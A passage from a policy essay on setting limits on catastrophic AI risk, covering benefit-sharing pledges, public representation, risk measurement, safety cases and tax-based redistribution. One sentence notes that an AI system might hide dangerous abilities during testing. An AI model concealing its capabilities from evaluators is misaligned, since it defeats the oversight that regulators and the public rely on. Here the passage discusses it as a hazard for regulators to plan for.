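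Binding promises of this kind exist in public health. Under a 2011 World Health Organization framework, vaccine manufacturers that receive influenza samples choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of their vaccine production during a pandemic. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. A regulator would need to forecast how much of the money or medicine would reach poor people and how soon, then compare their prospects with those they would have if the company waited.

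If the promised benefits are large enough, however, the benefit condition hardly limits the risk. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, a launch would meet it at any risk below 97%. The condition can make a shared gamble fairer, but it needs a separate limit on the probability of catastrophe.

### A say in setting the limit

A government could ask the worst off how much risk they would accept, instead of calculating what they should accept. This fits contractualism, but it is almost absent from current practice. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, nearly every company scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input about how much risk to tolerate. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for panels that would bring the public and other groups into these decisions.

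The EU has begun to develop some representation. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests. Anyone can also complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach of the rules it enforces, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. A complaint can help enforce a limit but doesn't give anyone a vote on where to set it. Neither channel reserves a place for people who are poor or ill, or for anyone outside Europe.

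When a catastrophe threatens all of humanity, including children and people not yet born, officials cannot invite everyone at risk to a meeting, as they can with the neighbours of a chemical plant. An assembly of 1,000 people chosen at random from the whole world would have about 100 members in extreme poverty, and the other 900 could outvote them. To give the worst off priority, the organisers could reserve more seats for them or require a separate majority among the poorest members.

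That might not make the limit stricter. Members with little to lose and much to gain could vote for more risk than a rich country's regulator would allow, and a planner who believed in representation would have to take the result seriously. The organisers would also have to describe the choice carefully, because in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment a change of wording reversed which option most people chose.

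### Can anyone measure the risk?

Critics can object that all these rules need probabilities that nobody has. Even for a familiar harm like cybercrime, the best estimate Anterola and colleagues found for the yearly cost was $500 billion, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they had to choose most of their model's other inputs themselves. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. Loss of control over AI has no past cases from which to estimate a frequency. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works badly when uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to quantify.

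Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that doesn't state how much risk it will tolerate still decides this implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and that outsiders then find it harder to challenge that decision or notice when the company starts tolerating more risk.

A cap also requires less precise risk estimates than weights do. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction from AI over the next ten years is above 0.1% can conclude that the risk exceeds a yearly cap of 1 in 10,000. If credible estimates fall on both sides of the cap, the regulator must decide who bears the burden of proof. Requiring the company to show that the risk is below the cap, with a margin for error, would favour the people exposed.

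Proving that an AI system meets such a limit is harder. Testers who ran 30,000 independent trials without a failure could be 95% confident that the chance of failure was below 1 in 10,000 per trial. But nobody can run trials of a global catastrophe, and an AI system might hide dangerous abilities during a test, so companies would have to rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ziosi and colleagues caution that a safety case can't rule out unknown dangers and may create false confidence.

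A regulator could still use a tolerated probability to set the capability thresholds. A company would then have to explain why the risk from a model just below its threshold stays under the limit. Stelling and colleagues found that no company currently justifies its thresholds this way.

### Should taxes do the redistributing?

In 1994 the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that legal rules should aim at efficiency and leave redistribution to the income tax. They reasoned that a rule shifting income to the poor discourages work, just as a tax does, and also makes the regulated activity less efficient.

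The argument is persuasive against weights based on income. Suppose a regulator can license an AI service on terms worth $50 million to people with half the median income, or on terms worth $100 million to people with the median income. If the poorer group's gains get a weight of 2.5, the regulator will choose the first option. But the government could choose the second, collect $60 million of the gains in tax and give it to the poorer group. Both groups would then be better off than under the first option.

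However, the government has to collect and pay out that $60 million. If it won't, the weights may be the only help the poorer group gets. Redistribution through taxes also mostly stops at national borders. An American company's profits won't reach a village in another country unless someone agrees to send them, and a benefit-sharing condition is one way to secure that agreement before the launch.

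The argument for leaving redistribution to taxes mostly fails for the risk of death. A tax on the winners can make up for lost income but not for lost lives, and no government could afford to pay everyone in advance for a 10% risk. The argument is therefore a reason against weighting small gains and losses of money, but it barely weakens the case for a cap on the risk of catastrophe.
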